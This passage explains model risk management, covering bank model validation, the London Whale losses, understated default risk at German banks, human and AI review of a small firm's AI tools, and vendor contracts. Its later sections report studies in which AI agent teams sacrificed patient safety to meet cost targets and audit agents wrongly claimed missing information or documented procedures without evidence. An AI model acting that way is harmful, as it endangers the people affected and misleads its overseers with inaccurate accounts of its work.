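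Advertising produces results faster than home sales do, since a player who installs an advertised game often does so within days. A daily comparison of predicted and actual responses would probably have shown the problem in February, when growth in the part of Unity's business that includes advertising slowed sharply after a strong January. Total revenue would not have shown it, because the software side did better than expected and revenue for the quarter still grew 36%, at the top of Unity's forecast.

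Checking the data before training on them might have caught the second fault even earlier, on the day the data arrived. Unity could have compared each customer's new data with that customer's usual pattern, using a population stability index, for example, and held back any batch that looked wrong. The company has not disclosed what was wrong with the data, so they may have looked normal. Unity said in May that it was adding monitoring, alerts and recovery systems.

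The wholesaler could make a simpler check on its own data. If a faulty import counted every sale twice, the stock tool would suggest orders about twice as large as they should be. Once a month, before the buyer relies on new suggestions, the bookkeeper could compare the total in the sales file with the roughly $500,000 the firm invoiced. This would take a few minutes and catch a doubled file. It would miss a mistake that moved sales from one product to another without changing the total, so the buyer should also look at the products whose suggested orders had changed most.

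## Independent challenge of models in banks

Tests and monitoring help only if someone acts on the results. A developer who has spent a year on a model may explain away a bad result, and a manager whose bonus depends on lending may prefer not to hear about it. Banks therefore rely on effective challenge by people who did not build the model. The Federal Reserve and other banking regulators expect this challenge throughout a model's life, from design to monitoring.

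### Expertise, independence and standing

Reviewers need expertise to find faults, independence to report them and standing to get them corrected. In this invented example, a bank's models contain 20 faults, and four kinds of reviewer look for them:

| Reviewers | Faults found | Faults reported | Faults corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on the developers' own team | 16 | 8 | 7 |
| A separate team with little modelling knowledge | 6 | 6 | 5 |
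| Separate experts whom managers can ignore | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Separate experts whom managers have to answer | 16 | 16 | 14 |

A weakness at any step limits the final result. The experts whom managers can ignore report as many faults as anyone, but the bank corrects only four of those faults. If the bank judged its reviewers by the number of findings, it would miss the problem.

Reviewers' standing usually comes from a formal power, such as the right to refuse approval or to take a dispute to an executive who doesn't depend on the model's profits. It also depends on how senior managers responded to earlier objections. If managers overruled the reviewers on the last three models, they may not bother to object to the fourth.

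### One finding from discovery to correction

Developers build and test a model, and the managers who use it can question results that look odd. Validators review the developers' work and run their own tests. Internal auditors check whether the reviews are rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies, but the agencies do not expect them to repeat any of this work. A bank may also hire outsiders to validate a model, but it should supervise them.

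The small-business default model from the section on testing can show how these roles fit together. The numbers are invented.

1. A validator looks at 400 past loans to firms less than two years old. The model predicted 12 defaults, but 24 firms defaulted. If the model were right, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 800 tests.
2. The validator reports the finding in writing, rates it as serious and sets a deadline for a correction.
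3. The developers reply that the loans come from a bad year. The validator checks older firms in the same year, finds 61 defaults where the model predicted 60, and rejects the explanation.
4. The head of risk agrees with the validator. Until the developers correct the model, loan officers must assess young firms without it.
5. The developers add the firm's age to the model. The validator tests the new version on 400 other loans to young firms. It predicts 23 defaults, 25 firms defaulted, and the validator closes the finding.
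6. Six months later, an auditor samples 50 loans to young firms from the restricted period and discovers that officers used the old model for nine of them. The auditor reports this as a failure of control, even though the model itself is now sound.

The fourth step depends on the head of risk having enough authority. If the head of lending could overrule the head of risk, the bank would keep using a faulty model despite having a correct report on file. The later steps depend on records, and the agencies note that good documentation helps a bank track recommendations, responses and exceptions. Without it, the auditor in the last step would have had no record of the restriction to check.

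### The 2026 change of emphasis

The 2011 guidance said people with no stake in a model should generally validate it, although it also told banks to judge independence by actions and outcomes. In the 2026 text, the agencies still ask for "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" and warn about conflicts of interest between developers and validators. They now add that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on how the bank organises its risk management.

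The Federal Reserve attributes the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. IBM Promontory's *Decoding the New Supervisory Guidance for Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's guide, also cites friction with the industry. It concludes that the agencies kept most of the old principles but described them in less detail.

A good argument for the change is that few people understand a new machine learning model, and many of them work for the team that built it. In the example above, the separate team with little modelling knowledge gets five faults corrected, while the experts who sit beside the developers get seven corrected even though they report only half of what they find. A separate department can also become a formality if its staff only rerun the developers' tests and sign the form.

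Banks with good separate review teams might use the new wording to save money. A bank that moved its best reviewers into the development team would correct seven faults instead of 14, and outsiders would find the drop hard to notice because an examiner can check a reporting line in a minute but has to repeat some of the review to judge its rigour. A reviewer who shares a manager and a bonus pool with the developers also has a reason to leave out an awkward result, and nobody outside the team would know.

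The new emphasis therefore seems most useful for banks that can't afford a separate team of experts. But the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets, and most of those can probably afford one.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had a model review group, risk limits and an internal audit department in 2012, when its Chief Investment Office lost $6.2 billion. The office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*, a Yale case study by Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick (2014), the bank's chief executive and chief financial officer told the office in December 2011 to shrink this portfolio.

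The traders also had orders to keep trading costs low and to preserve the chance of profiting from bankruptcies. They tried to meet all these aims by buying some contracts and selling others, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in three months. The press nicknamed the senior trader, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its own value-at-risk limit on four consecutive days and also the higher limit for the whole bank. A new risk model was awaiting approval at the time. The exhibits in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) include an internal email from that month advising colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The writer of another email estimated that the new model would reduce the office's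 value-at-risk to about $76 million, from the more than $115 million the bank was reporting. The writer expected final approval the following Monday and added, "Limit issues should therefore cease". The office switched to the new model on Monday, 30 January.

These emails show that staff saw approval of the method as a way out of a limit breach. They don't prove that the validators gave in, since the validators may have approved the method on its merits. An unsigned case study on the website Forensic Legibility argues that the bank considered whether the new method was defensible but gave too little weight to who had proposed it. The office that asked for the change held the positions that would look safer under the new model.

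A bank can guard against this without deciding whether anyone acted in bad faith. Switching models appeared to halve the office's value-at-risk immediately, so JPMorgan could have halved the office's limit until its reviewers had explained the difference. The switch would then not have allowed the office to take more risk. Running both models side by side for a few months would have served a similar purpose.

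JPMorgan later found operational mistakes in the new model, in addition to the formula error described in the first section, and went back to the old model. Other safeguards also failed. Zeissler and colleagues recount that the traders reported unusually favourable values for their largest positions to make the losses look smaller. The office's own valuation control group and the bank's controller both reviewed these values, and neither objected. The bank eventually reduced its reported revenue for the quarter by $660 million.

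Managers obeyed only one limit, a fairly simple cap on the portfolio's expected loss if credit spreads (the extra interest investors demand for the risk of default) widened by a tenth. The portfolio broke this limit on 22 March, and the head of the office, Ina Drew, stopped the trading when she found out the next day. By then the positions were so large that the losses kept growing as the bank closed them, partly because other investors knew what it held and traded against it. JPMorgan also paid $1.02 billion in penalties to American and British regulators.

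JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) summarises the bank's own reports, published in January 2013, and lists the recommendations of a board committee. The committee said the board should make clear to managers what it expects of the "capabilities, stature, and independence" of risk staff, qualities very close to the three conditions for effective challenge. It also recommended more risk experts in internal audit and more systematic reports to the board on model approvals. It wanted the board's risk committee to approve any hiring or firing of the chief risk officer, which would make it harder to remove one who blocked a profitable trade.

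JPMorgan had the right departments, but its board still concluded that expertise, independence and standing all needed attention. This partly supports the agencies' view that the organisation chart matters less than the review. But it also shows how much pressure reviewers can face when a business unit needs a particular answer. Reviewers inside that unit would probably find that pressure even harder to resist.

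### Understated risk at German banks

The best evidence on how often banks accept convenient models comes from Germany, which introduced the Basel II capital rules in 2007. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Under the rules, a bank could use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of default, and lower estimates meant it needed less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model first. The bank then had to validate it every year and adjust it if its estimates didn't match actual defaults.

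*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studied loans of at least €1.5 million in the German central bank's credit register. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45, including the largest, adopted the model-based rules. These banks moved their loans to the new rules one portfolio at a time over several years, so the researchers could compare estimates for the same firm.

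Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of the 45 banks, and both estimate the chance that the toolmaker will default within a year. At the first bank, the loan is already under the new rules, so the estimate affects how much capital the bank needs. At the second, the loan is in a portfolio still waiting for approval, so the estimate has no such effect.

For the same firm in the same year, estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the bank's required capital. If the second bank put the toolmaker's chance of default at 0.38%, the median in the study, the first would typically put it at about 0.27% to 0.30%. This would lower the capital the first bank needed for the loan by 12.5% to 17.5%.

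The researchers' back-of-the-envelope calculation was that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates instead of their own estimates. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues calculated that the estimates were too low by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, or five to ten unexpected defaults for every 1,000 borrowers.

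Behn and colleagues report that banks charged higher interest on the loans with understated risk, which suggests that they knew the loans were riskier. The understatement was greatest where banks had most to gain, such as at banks that were short of capital. The same 45 banks did not show this downward bias in estimates that didn't affect their capital, so they could evidently estimate risk reasonably well when they had no reason to prefer a low number. The data run to 2012 and include a severe recession, which could have led to honest mistakes, but a recession would affect both estimates for the toolmaker.

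When an existing loan moved to the new rules, the bank's estimate of that borrower's default risk did not change significantly, so the underestimation does not seem to have been crude cheating either. It was worse for new loans. Estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell further short of actual default rates than estimates for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010.

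The researchers suggest one way this could happen. A loan officer may know that a firm has weak managers, even though its accounts don't show it. Under the new rules, recording that knowledge would cost the bank capital, so the officer has less reason to write it down. A validator could check every formula in the model without noticing that this information was missing.

Behn and colleagues published the study in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022, again concluding that banks systematically underreported risk. They cite three studies that confirm their findings in other settings. In one, Plosser and Santos (2014) used American syndicated loans, in which several banks jointly lend to one borrower, so they too could compare different banks' estimates for the same firm. They found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risk.

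### What validation may have prevented

The German banks' models went through supervisory approval and annual validation, yet their estimates were too low in every year of the study. This is a poor result for formal review, but the study cannot show how much the review helped, because it has no comparison group of similar models that were not validated. Without review, the estimates might have been even lower.

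Known cases are also limited as evidence, because they make validation look worse than it is. JPMorgan's loss is famous because the checks failed. When a validator finds a wrong formula before anyone uses the model, there is no loss and usually no public record.

Challenge may be more effective when reviewers can compare a model's estimates with an outside figure. In Germany, the understatement was weaker for firms that also had a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues think banks may have been more careful with these firms because supervisors could compare the banks' estimates with the rating. Only 0.1% of the firms in the sample had such a rating, so the evidence is thin, but the idea makes sense because a reviewer with an outside figure can point to a specific gap, which the developers then have to explain.

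The researchers suggest instead that simpler rules with less discretion might work better than complex models that supervisors find hard to check. The understatement was much larger under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. The later Basel III rules limit how far banks can reduce their capital by using their own models.

On this evidence, the case for copying independent challenge outside banking rests more on reasoning than on measured results. A firm that copies it also needs to consider who benefits from a wrong answer. The example wholesaler has no capital requirement, so it can't save money by understating its risk to a supervisor. But suppose the owner wants to borrow $100,000 and has two cash forecasts. In the first, the balance never falls below $40,000, and in the second, it drops to $15,000 overdrawn. The owner has a reason to show the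 lender the first, and a colleague who also wants the loan may not object. The firm would be better protected if the owner chose the forecasting method before seeing either result and kept both forecasts to check which was closer to the actual bank balance 13 weeks later.

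## Human review of AI output in a small firm

The wholesaler's owner chose the cash forecast, reads it every week and acts on it. Nobody else at the firm could tell a good forecast from a bad one. The bookkeeper is in a similar position with the invoice tool, because the only person who checks it is also the person whose work it saves. Banks want reviewers to have expertise, independence and standing. The owner has ample standing and some expertise but is not independent.

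### Approving an action or watching it

The OCC's framework for examiners describes two kinds of human control. A person "in the loop" approves an output before anyone uses it. A person "on the loop" watches the system work and, in Morrison Foerster's summary, needs the authority and practical ability to step in. A bank may choose between them based on how much the system handles and on some of the criteria it uses to rank its AI, such as reversibility.

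Approval suits actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. The wholesaler's 900 invoices a month come to about 43 per working day, few enough for the bookkeeper to look at each payment briefly. But if the bookkeeper releases a week's 208 payments with one click, they are approved without being reviewed.

Watching is less realistic, because nobody in a firm of 25 can monitor a tool all the time, and a payment sent at night would be gone by morning. The firm can make watching practical by adding a delay. If the tool schedules each payment for the following afternoon and sends the bookkeeper a list in the morning, the bookkeeper has several hours to stop one. Expense codes need no delay, since the bookkeeper can move a cost to the right account weeks later, as long as the firm hasn't yet filed its tax return.

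### How many errors reviewers catch

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a US survey of 1,503 people in May 2025. About 75% of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they checked it at least some of the time. These answers are self-reported, and experiments measure whether the checking works.

The study closest to office work is *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft. The researchers gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review five documents containing planted errors. In the final sample of 813 managers, those who believed that an AI tool had written the documents caught about 41% of the errors. They were experienced and reviewed such documents as part of their jobs, but they had only about four minutes per document.

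How often reviewers catch an error also depends on the kind of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked emissions figures presented as an AI's readings of tables in company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures and the mistakes themselves. The workers corrected 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying the rules shown on the screen. A wrong expense code is usually of this last kind. A $390 shelf repair coded as goods for resale has the right supplier, date and amount, so a reviewer has to consider what the shelf is for to notice the mistake.

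As AI improves, misreadings and errors of professional judgement may make up a larger share of its mistakes. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that build financial spreadsheets, found that stronger agents made far fewer mechanical errors, such as recording a payroll-tax payment as money coming in, but no fewer misreadings or errors of professional judgement.

Some studies find much less over-reliance. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first judgement about 7% of the time, but the experts were still more accurate overall with AI than without. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US Military Academy did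 so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

The 7% and 9% are narrower measures than the 41% because they count only errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish these from errors of omission, where a person misses a problem that the tool did not flag. For example, a reviewer may miss a change to a supplier's bank details if the invoice tool gives no warning about it.

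If the wholesaler's tool makes 18 errors a month and the bookkeeper does as well as those managers, the bookkeeper will catch about 7 and miss 11. The real result could be worse, because errors were more common in the experiments. Four of the seven tables on which Beck and colleagues scored each worker contained an error, while the bookkeeper sees 49 correct invoices for every wrong one and may stop expecting to find any. But the bookkeeper knows the firm's suppliers, and the online workers knew nothing about the companies in the tables. Imperfect review can still pay for itself, since checking the 72 largest invoices covers its cost at a catch rate of about 18%, well below the managers' 41%.

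### What makes reviewers better or worse

In the study by Beck and colleagues, a worker's attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of accuracy. Among the about 1,230 workers who had answered a survey on their attitudes a week earlier, the more sceptical ones missed fewer errors. This correlation doesn't prove that making people sceptical would help. But in a small firm, whoever chose the tool is likely to be its keenest user, and so a doubtful choice of reviewer.

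Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Some workers had to type in the right figure after rejecting a wrong one, and this extra effort led them to reject fewer figures. They therefore missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. For payments, a missed error costs much more than a false alarm, so the bookkeeper should be able to hold an invoice with one click and sort it out later.

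Time pressure did not make the pathologists follow bad AI advice more often, but it made the resulting mistakes larger because they relied more on the AI when rushed. Experienced pathologists relied on it less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that the review went well.

The name given to an AI tool might affect how well people review its work. Wiles and colleagues told some managers that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had drafted the documents. Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the label made no significant difference overall, but lowered the review score by 16% among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the effect as 18% fewer errors found and does not mention that it applies to a subgroup.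 Only about a quarter of the managers surveyed worked at such companies, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. A clearer finding concerns second reviews, which always take somebody's time in a small firm. Among managers who thought an AI tool had written the documents, 98% wanted a second review when it was free, and 45% did when it could cost them money.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model to show the harm of trusting AI output too much. The model assumes that a document contains at most one error that matters, which takes κ minutes on average to find and R minutes to fix. Missing it leads to c minutes of lost time later. If the chance of an error is q, the reviewer should check for κ × ln(q/q†) minutes, where q† = κ/(c − R) is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, q† is about 0.85%.

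| True error rate | Rate the reviewer believes | Minutes spent checking | Documents with an error that gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% |
| 2% | 2% | 4.3 | 0.85% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.8 | 8.5% |

Between the first two rows, the tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but a sensible reviewer then checks less, so the firm saves time and just as many errors get through. In the last row, the reviewer trusts the tool ten times too much and saves more than 11 minutes per document, but lets through ten times as many errors. Lijo's formula, which includes the later effects of those errors, gives a net loss of about 33 minutes per document. An owner who measured only the time saved would think this third reviewer was the best. The exact figures depend on the assumption about how people find errors, but the general pattern of faster review and less accurate work does not.

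One remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that found this reduces over-reliance. The bookkeeper could code ten invoices a week without looking at the AI's suggestions, then compare the two sets of codes. This would take about ten minutes and keep the bookkeeper in practice.

### Accountants and shopkeepers using AI

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and mid-sized firms, using data from a company that sells AI accounting software. MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that accountants who used AI finished the monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post that quotes an early version of Choi and Xie's paper, reports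 that they supported 55% more clients a week and that heavy users spent about 3.5 hours less a week on data entry.

The evidence on quality is weaker. The AI users' ledgers had 12% more separate accounts, so they were more detailed but not necessarily more accurate. A tool that spread shelf repairs across three wrong accounts would also raise that number. The accountants also chose whether to use AI, and those with more clients may have adopted it sooner. A pilot experiment avoided this problem by assigning AI at random, and according to the blog, people given AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. The study's registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (2024), describes a plan to recruit about 300 accountants for such an experiment, but its latest version, from April 2025, lists no results.

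The software in the study displayed a confidence score beside its suggestions. According to a summary by Stanford GSB, senior accountants stepped in when the score dropped, but junior staff were more likely to accept suggestions even when the software had marked them as uncertain. A low score helps only if the reader knows what else the answer might be. The more experienced accountants also used AI more for coding transactions and less for accruals (costs that a firm records before the bill arrives), which take more judgement.

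The wholesaler could check whether such scores are accurate. If the tool gives 100 invoices a confidence score of 90%, it should be wrong on about 10 of them. If it is wrong on 25, the bookkeeper should stop using a high score as a reason to skip reviewing an invoice.

For business advice, the best evidence is a randomised trial in Kenya. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 entrepreneurs for five months and gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-4. An earlier version of the paper reported that the assistant made performance about 8% worse for entrepreneurs who had been doing badly before the trial and just over 15% better for those who had been doing well. The version in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10%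 and says only that the stronger group "may have benefited". It finds no significant effect on average.

The stronger and weaker entrepreneurs asked GPT-4 similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A price cut, for example, can help a shop with unsold stock and hurt one that already sells everything it has. Choosing between such suggestions takes judgement that the weaker entrepreneurs may have already lacked. Owners in trouble may therefore be the least able to sort a chatbot's answers, although they have the most reason to ask for its help. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a newer model would probably offer fewer bad ideas, but it would still lack any information the owner forgot to mention.

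### Substitutes for an independent reviewer

A firm without a spare expert can get some expertise and some independence from separate sources. Independence matters because a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose two reviewers each catch 41% of the wholesaler's 18 monthly errors. About 6 errors remain if their misses are unrelated, but about 11 remain if they miss the same ones, as many as with one reviewer.

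| Check | Expertise | Independence | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside accountant | High on tax and accounts | Fairly high | Wrong expense or tax codes | Goods that never arrived |
| Bank reconciliation | None | High | Payments missing from the books or recorded at the wrong amount | Wrong codes; overcharges paid and recorded alike |
| A second person releases payments | Knows the suppliers | Moderate | An unfamiliar payee or an odd amount | Anything the payment list leaves out |
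| A second AI | Varies by task | Low if it uses the same model or data | Differences between documents | Facts that appear in no document |

An outside accountant can tell a repair from goods for resale and has no attachment to the tool. But accountants often see the books only after the month or year has ended, and a few $390 repairs are hard to notice in a yearly total. The owner could ask the accountant to review 30 random codes each quarter. The owner could also ask whether the accountant uses AI for this, since an accountant who accepts a similar tool's suggestions provides less of a second opinion. The owner can also ignore the accountant, so this check depends on the owner's willingness to act on the findings.

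Bank reconciliation means matching the firm's records with the bank's, payment by payment. If the tool records a $390 payment as $930, the two won't match. But if the tool reads a $1,080 bill as $1,200, pays $1,200 and records $1,200, the records will still match. The supplier's monthly statement would show the overpayment as a $120 credit. It would also list an invoice as unpaid if the money had gone to a fraudster, though by then recovering the money could be difficult.

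The oldest protection is to have one person prepare a payment and another release it. AI can weaken this without anyone deciding to drop it. If the bookkeeper used to prepare payments for the owner to release, and now releases payments that the tool prepares, the process still has two steps but involves only one person. The owner could go back to releasing the 72 largest payments, about 17 a week, and should check the invoice and delivery record for each. An owner who reads only the tool's summary would approve any misreading it contains.

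### A second AI as the checker

A second AI is cheap to run and doesn't get tired, but like a human reviewer, it can rely too much on the first AI's work. Lijo had an AI reviewer check nine figures in short company briefs that another AI had drafted. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. The experiment covered one model, but a firm can easily act on the result by leaving praise of the first tool out of the second tool's instructions.

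Teams of AI agents have a further weakness. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents, one manager and eight programmers, that all ran on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had a safety target of catching 95% of cases and a cost target of $1,000 per patient, and no program could meet both.

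The teams tended to give up more safety than the single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the two weakest models, the gap was about 5 points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't assume that a stronger model makes a safer team, or that a good result on one task will carry over to another.

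Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main reason the single agent did better than the teams in the sepsis task. Each agent in a team kept to its own part of the program, and the teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it harmed patients, or fix it when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to 4. The link was weaker in the news task.

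Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy combined a written statement of what the whole system had to achieve with one agent that was responsible for safety and could change any part of the program. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was about 32 percentage points higher with this remedy than with the ordinary team. All the models were Anthropic's, and the study did not include bookkeeping.

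The wholesaler would therefore probably do better with one checker responsible for the whole payment than with a chain of small AI checks, each covering only the code, the amount or the supplier. The checker should see the invoice, the order, the delivery record and the bank details on file, and be able to hold a payment but not release one.

The firm should also make the checker list the documents it read and allow it to answer "cannot tell". In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on audit work, some agents read only the most obvious document and concluded that the information they needed did not exist. Others wrote up a procedure even though the evidence for it was missing. The bookkeeper can test the checker by adding a few false invoices each month. A checker from a different developer may be safer, though two models can still make the same mistake if they learned from similar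 data.

### Errors that none of these checks can see

All these checks compare one record with another, so they miss errors that leave the records in agreement. If the stock tool orders too much after one customer's bulk purchase, the order, delivery, invoice and payment will all match, and the accountant will code the purchase correctly, while the excess stock sits in the warehouse. If the cash forecast is too low and the owner takes out a loan the firm didn't need, the bank statement will correctly show the interest every month.

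Bad advice can leave even less evidence. If the owner decides not to bid for a good contract because of a chatbot's advice, the firm will have no record of what it lost.

In a small firm, the owner has to provide the second opinion, and it helps to form it before opening the forecast. The owner could write down a rough guess of the cash balance in 13 weeks. If the guess is $80,000 and the tool shows $140,000, one of them is wrong, and checking the largest unpaid invoices may be enough to find out which. The buyer could do the same with the ten best-selling products.

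## Tools bought from vendors

Software companies built all of the wholesaler's AI tools and decide when to change them. Banks also buy many of their models, and some vendors tell the banks very little about them.

### What a bank does with a bought model

A short section of SR 26-2 covers vendor models. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but they still want the bank, or an outsider it hires, to validate the model. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, data and performance, then compare its outputs with real outcomes for as long as the bank uses it. If it customises the model, it should record and justify the changes.

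Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts small-business defaults. The vendor won't share the formula, but it discloses that it built the model mostly on loans to shops and restaurants. A third of the bank's borrowers are farms, so the bank tests the model on 3,000 of its own past loans. The model predicts 40 defaults among the 2,000 loans to other businesses, close to the actual 42. It predicts 20 among the 1,000 farm loans, but the actual number was 35, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Even without seeing the formula, the bank could multiply its farm estimates by 1.75, record the test as its reason, and check next year whether the correction still fits.

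The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, issued in 2023 by the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators, covers vendors of every kind. It holds a bank as responsible for work it buys as for work it does itself. When a vendor withholds information, the bank should note what is missing and consider other sources of information, extra controls or a different vendor. A small firm can do the same. If the vendor won't disclose how often the invoice tool miscodes, the owner can record that in the inventory and keep the bookkeeper's checks in place.

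### What a bank can negotiate

The 2023 guidance lists contract terms that a bank may want. A small firm that accepts a vendor's standard subscription agreement usually gets much less.

| Subject | What a bank may ask for | What a small subscriber usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Agreed measures, with penalties for poor results | No promise of accuracy |
| Changes | Notice of changes that could affect the service | Notice of some changes to the contract; software updates may arrive unannounced |
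| Inspection | Independent audits, and the right to carry out its own | Whatever reports the vendor chooses to share |
| Losses | A liability limit in proportion to the possible loss | A liability limit tied to the subscription price |
| Leaving | Its data back, and reasonable time to move | The right to cancel, often with a way to export data |

The guidance for banks lists mergers, new subcontractors and changes in key staff as examples of changes to report, but not new versions of a model. A bank that wants notice of new versions should write that into the contract. The guidance also warns against performance measures that reward speed without regard for accuracy. If a vendor earned a bonus for every invoice it processed within a minute, it would have a reason to let doubtful ones through.

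The agencies proposed a replacement for this 2023 guidance in September 2026. The replacement would drop the lists of contract terms and rely more on each bank's judgement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The public can comment until 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), so the 2023 guidance still stands, though neither version is binding.

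Small banks often can't get these terms either. In a request for information, the OCC (2025) acknowledged that mergers among vendors can leave community banks with less negotiating power, and it counted AI among the essential services these banks buy. Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026) reports that regulators also think core providers, which run a bank's accounts and payments, sometimes give banks little transparency. A bank may be unable to leave such a vendor because of exit fees and a lack of realistic alternatives, according to PYMNTS's *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (2026).

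PYMNTS's *FinTechs and Community Banks Tell OCC to Open the Data Pipes* reports that Fiserv, a large core banking provider, says it makes tools affordable by spreading development costs across thousands of clients. This also explains how the wholesaler can get a capable chatbot for $30 a month. But a vendor with thousands of clients has little reason to rewrite its contract for one of them.

Past terms from two widely used products illustrate what small customers accept. In its 11 December 2024 terms for individual ChatGPT users, OpenAI warned them not to treat output as a "sole source of truth or factual information" or as a substitute for professional advice. It limited its liability to the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. It promised 30 days' notice of changes to the terms that would materially harm users, but not of changes to the model. In its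 QuickBooks Online terms from the early 2020s, Intuit said it was not in the business of giving accounting or tax advice, limited its liability to 12 months of fees, and reserved the right to change the service. Both companies revise their terms, so an owner needs to read the version in force.

If a contract limits the vendor's liability to 12 months of fees, the wholesaler could recover at most $360 for a wrong answer from its chatbot. If its accounting software costs $100 a month and a fault sends $20,000 to the wrong account, the limit would be $1,200, or 6% of the loss. Courts don't always enforce such limits, but a firm shouldn't rely on a court setting one aside.

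The 2023 guidance suggests that a bank with little bargaining power decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, find another vendor or do the work in-house. The wholesaler can bring a single step in-house by having its bookkeeper release every payment. It would then rely less on a vendor that would owe it at most $1,200.

### When the vendor changes the product

When a vendor alters a model, the results can change for every customer, often on the same day. In spring 2026, users complained for about six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for writing software, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes. The last two columns of the table show the chance that a customer who tested the tool at regular intervals would have run a test while each change was in effect.

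| Change | In effect | Monthly test | Weekly test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The default setting made the model think less before answering | 4 March to 7 April | 100% | 100% |
| A bug made the model keep forgetting its earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 50% | 100% |
| A new instruction told the model to keep its answers short | 16 to 20 April | 13% | 57% |

Anthropic announced the new default setting in a message inside the product, and most users kept it. The other two problems were harder to see, even for Anthropic. Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Weeks of internal testing showed no harm from the instruction to be brief, but one test in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Some Anthropic staff also used a different version of the product from the public one, and the company now plans for more of them to use the public version.

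InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users' complaints didn't match because each change affected different users at different times. Some customers cancelled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic says that users who sent specific, reproducible examples helped it find the faults.

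The models kept the same names, so a customer who checked only the version number would not have noticed the changes. Anthropic also reports that the changes did not affect its API, which other companies use to build products on its models. An accounting program built on Claude through the API would therefore not have had these faults.

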